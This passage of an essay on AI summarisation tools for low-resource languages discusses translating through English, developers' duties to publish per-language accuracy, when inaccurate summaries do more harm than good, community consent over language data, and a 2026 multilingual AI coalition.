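If English summaries are good and translation is cheap, developers could translate into and out of English instead of supporting thousands of languages directly. Lucas and colleagues discuss this approach for safety filters. They accept that translated filters catch obvious problems, but say that translation adds delay and cost, removes cultural context and makes English the standard for judging text in other languages.

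Whether translating through English improves summaries depends on the model and the language. In tests, it helped some weak models but made most good ones worse.

Some translation errors are hard to notice but can remove vital information from a summary. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, describes an example from a Gates Foundation report. A pregnant woman in Malawi says that her water has broken, and a model translates this literally as having "thrown away water". A summariser working from that translation could reasonably omit the phrase as unimportant. A midwife reading the summary would then not learn that the woman's water had broken, even though the summary was faithful to the translation.

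Translation is a sensible stopgap where tests show that it works better than summarizing directly, but developers have to run those tests for each language and each use. Being able to translate doesn't justify ignoring a language on the assumption that English is good enough.

### What developers owe speakers of small languages

Arguments for serving every language often appeal to rights. As Occhini and colleagues note, the UN recognises indigenous peoples' right to "revitalise, use, develop and transmit" their languages. But this is a claim on governments, and it doesn't by itself oblige a company to build a summariser in 7,000 languages. Joshi and colleagues themselves call lifting class 0 languages into the digital world "probably impossible".

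Cost is a better excuse for leaving some languages out than for distributing models as unevenly as they are now. English gained up to 50,000 models on Hugging Face in one year, and another one adds almost nothing for English speakers. Languages at the bottom of the ranking, such as Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained about four a year. In 2013, when Somali and Igbo had no translation system, Microsoft released one for Klingon, a language invented for television.

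Ordinary incentives won't close this gap. Blasi and colleagues found that the wealth of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Papers that covered more languages didn't attract more citations, so researchers gain little from the extra work.

A narrower duty is easier to defend. Developers who market a summariser as multilingual should publish how well it works in each language, including those it handles worst. Lucas and colleagues recommend this for safety and want developers to state where a model falls short. They don't demand equal amounts of training text either, and they would begin with about 20 widely used languages. The duty is stronger when a public service relies on the tool, because an asylum seeker or a patient can't choose a different one.

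### When a poor summary is worse than none

People who can't read an article in its original language can still learn what it is about from a bad summary, and that may be better than nothing. But a bad summary can also give them the wrong deadline for an appeal. Whether bad summaries are better than none depends on the stakes and on how often the summaries are right.

Suppose that a correct summary is worth b to the reader, and that a wrong one costs c compared with having no summary. If the summary is right with probability p, it is worth having when:

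p > c / (b + c)

For light news, a wrong summary might do as much harm as a correct one does good, so a tool is useful if it is right more than half the time. For a legal deadline, a wrong summary might do nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, so the tool has to be right more than 90% of the time. A tool that is right 95% of the time in English and 80% in Yoruba would then, on average, help English speakers and harm Yoruba speakers, although its developer offers both groups the same product.

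Withholding the Yoruba version would prevent that harm but leave Yoruba speakers without a summary. They may also have fewer alternatives. If a summary is worth three times as much to someone with no other way to learn what the document says, the threshold falls to 75%, and the Yoruba tool becomes worth using.

These numbers are invented, and a real estimate is difficult because hardly anyone knows p. Aharoni and colleagues' ratings of Yoruba summaries don't supply it, because their test penalizes an added first name as well as a wrong date. Some failures are also safer than others. A Khmer speaker can see at once that a summary is in English and ignore it, but nothing in a fluent Khmer summary shows that a date is wrong. Improving a model's fluency faster than its accuracy could therefore make it more harmful.

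### Who controls the text

Misra and colleagues write that the only solution is to build good training datasets for low-resource languages. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* also calls for more text in under-represented languages and for investment in local developers. Both proposals involve collecting text, and some communities object to how companies have done this so far.

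E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs Mozilla Data Collective, told Pollard that the "original sin" was training AI tools on language scraped from the internet. The organisation's platform lets communities share recordings and texts on their own terms. Lucas and colleagues go further and defend a community's right to refuse, since it may fear surveillance or the misuse of its culture. They point to Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data.

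Communities can keep control without refusing all use. Lucas and colleagues propose tiered consent, under which a community could allow research but forbid commercial use, and agreements to share any benefits. They also urge support for projects in which speakers help decide what to build, such as Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages.

If a community keeps its text out of training, models will stay weak in its language, and members who wanted better summaries will lose out. Members also rarely agree on everything, so someone has to decide who speaks for the community. But a developer who collects text without consent makes the decision for them, and it is hard to reverse, because removing a text from a dataset doesn't remove what a trained model learned from it. A community that refuses can still agree later, which is a good reason to ask first, even if it delays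 better models.

### Public policy on language coverage

Governments influence which languages get models mostly through older language policy. Occhini and colleagues attribute the large number of models for Finnish and the Sami languages to the European Union's long-standing support for minority languages. Wealth alone doesn't have this effect, since many of the languages with no models are concentrated in wealthy California and Queensland, even though the UN declared 2022 to 2032 the International Decade of Indigenous Languages. Occhini and colleagues also built an index to help governments choose where to spend. It rates each language's readiness for AI using 29 features, such as existing data and internet access.

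The largest recent commitment combines public and private money. Sixty initial signatories agreed in September 2026 to widen language coverage, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The agreement, published as the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a goal of enabling 3.4 billion people to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Masakhane, the World Bank, UNICEF, a Senegalese ministry and the UK's Foreign Office, but not Te Hiku Media.

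The goal doesn't define how well a tool must work, so a summariser with a utility of 0.3 in some language could count as reaching all its speakers. The signatories plan to develop benchmarks, and a secretariat will track what each of them promised, but Pollard reports that they were still working out how to govern the coalition.

The agreement's signatories also promise open data and respect for communities' control over it, and these promises can conflict. If an open licence lets every developer use a dataset, a community can't allow research but forbid commercial use. The signatories will have to decide which promise to put first, or accept that some of the data won't be open.

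Public bodies could start by publishing accuracy figures by language for the tools they already use. The UK government signed the agreement through its Foreign Office, but its Home Office has not yet published these figures for the tool that summarises asylum interviews.
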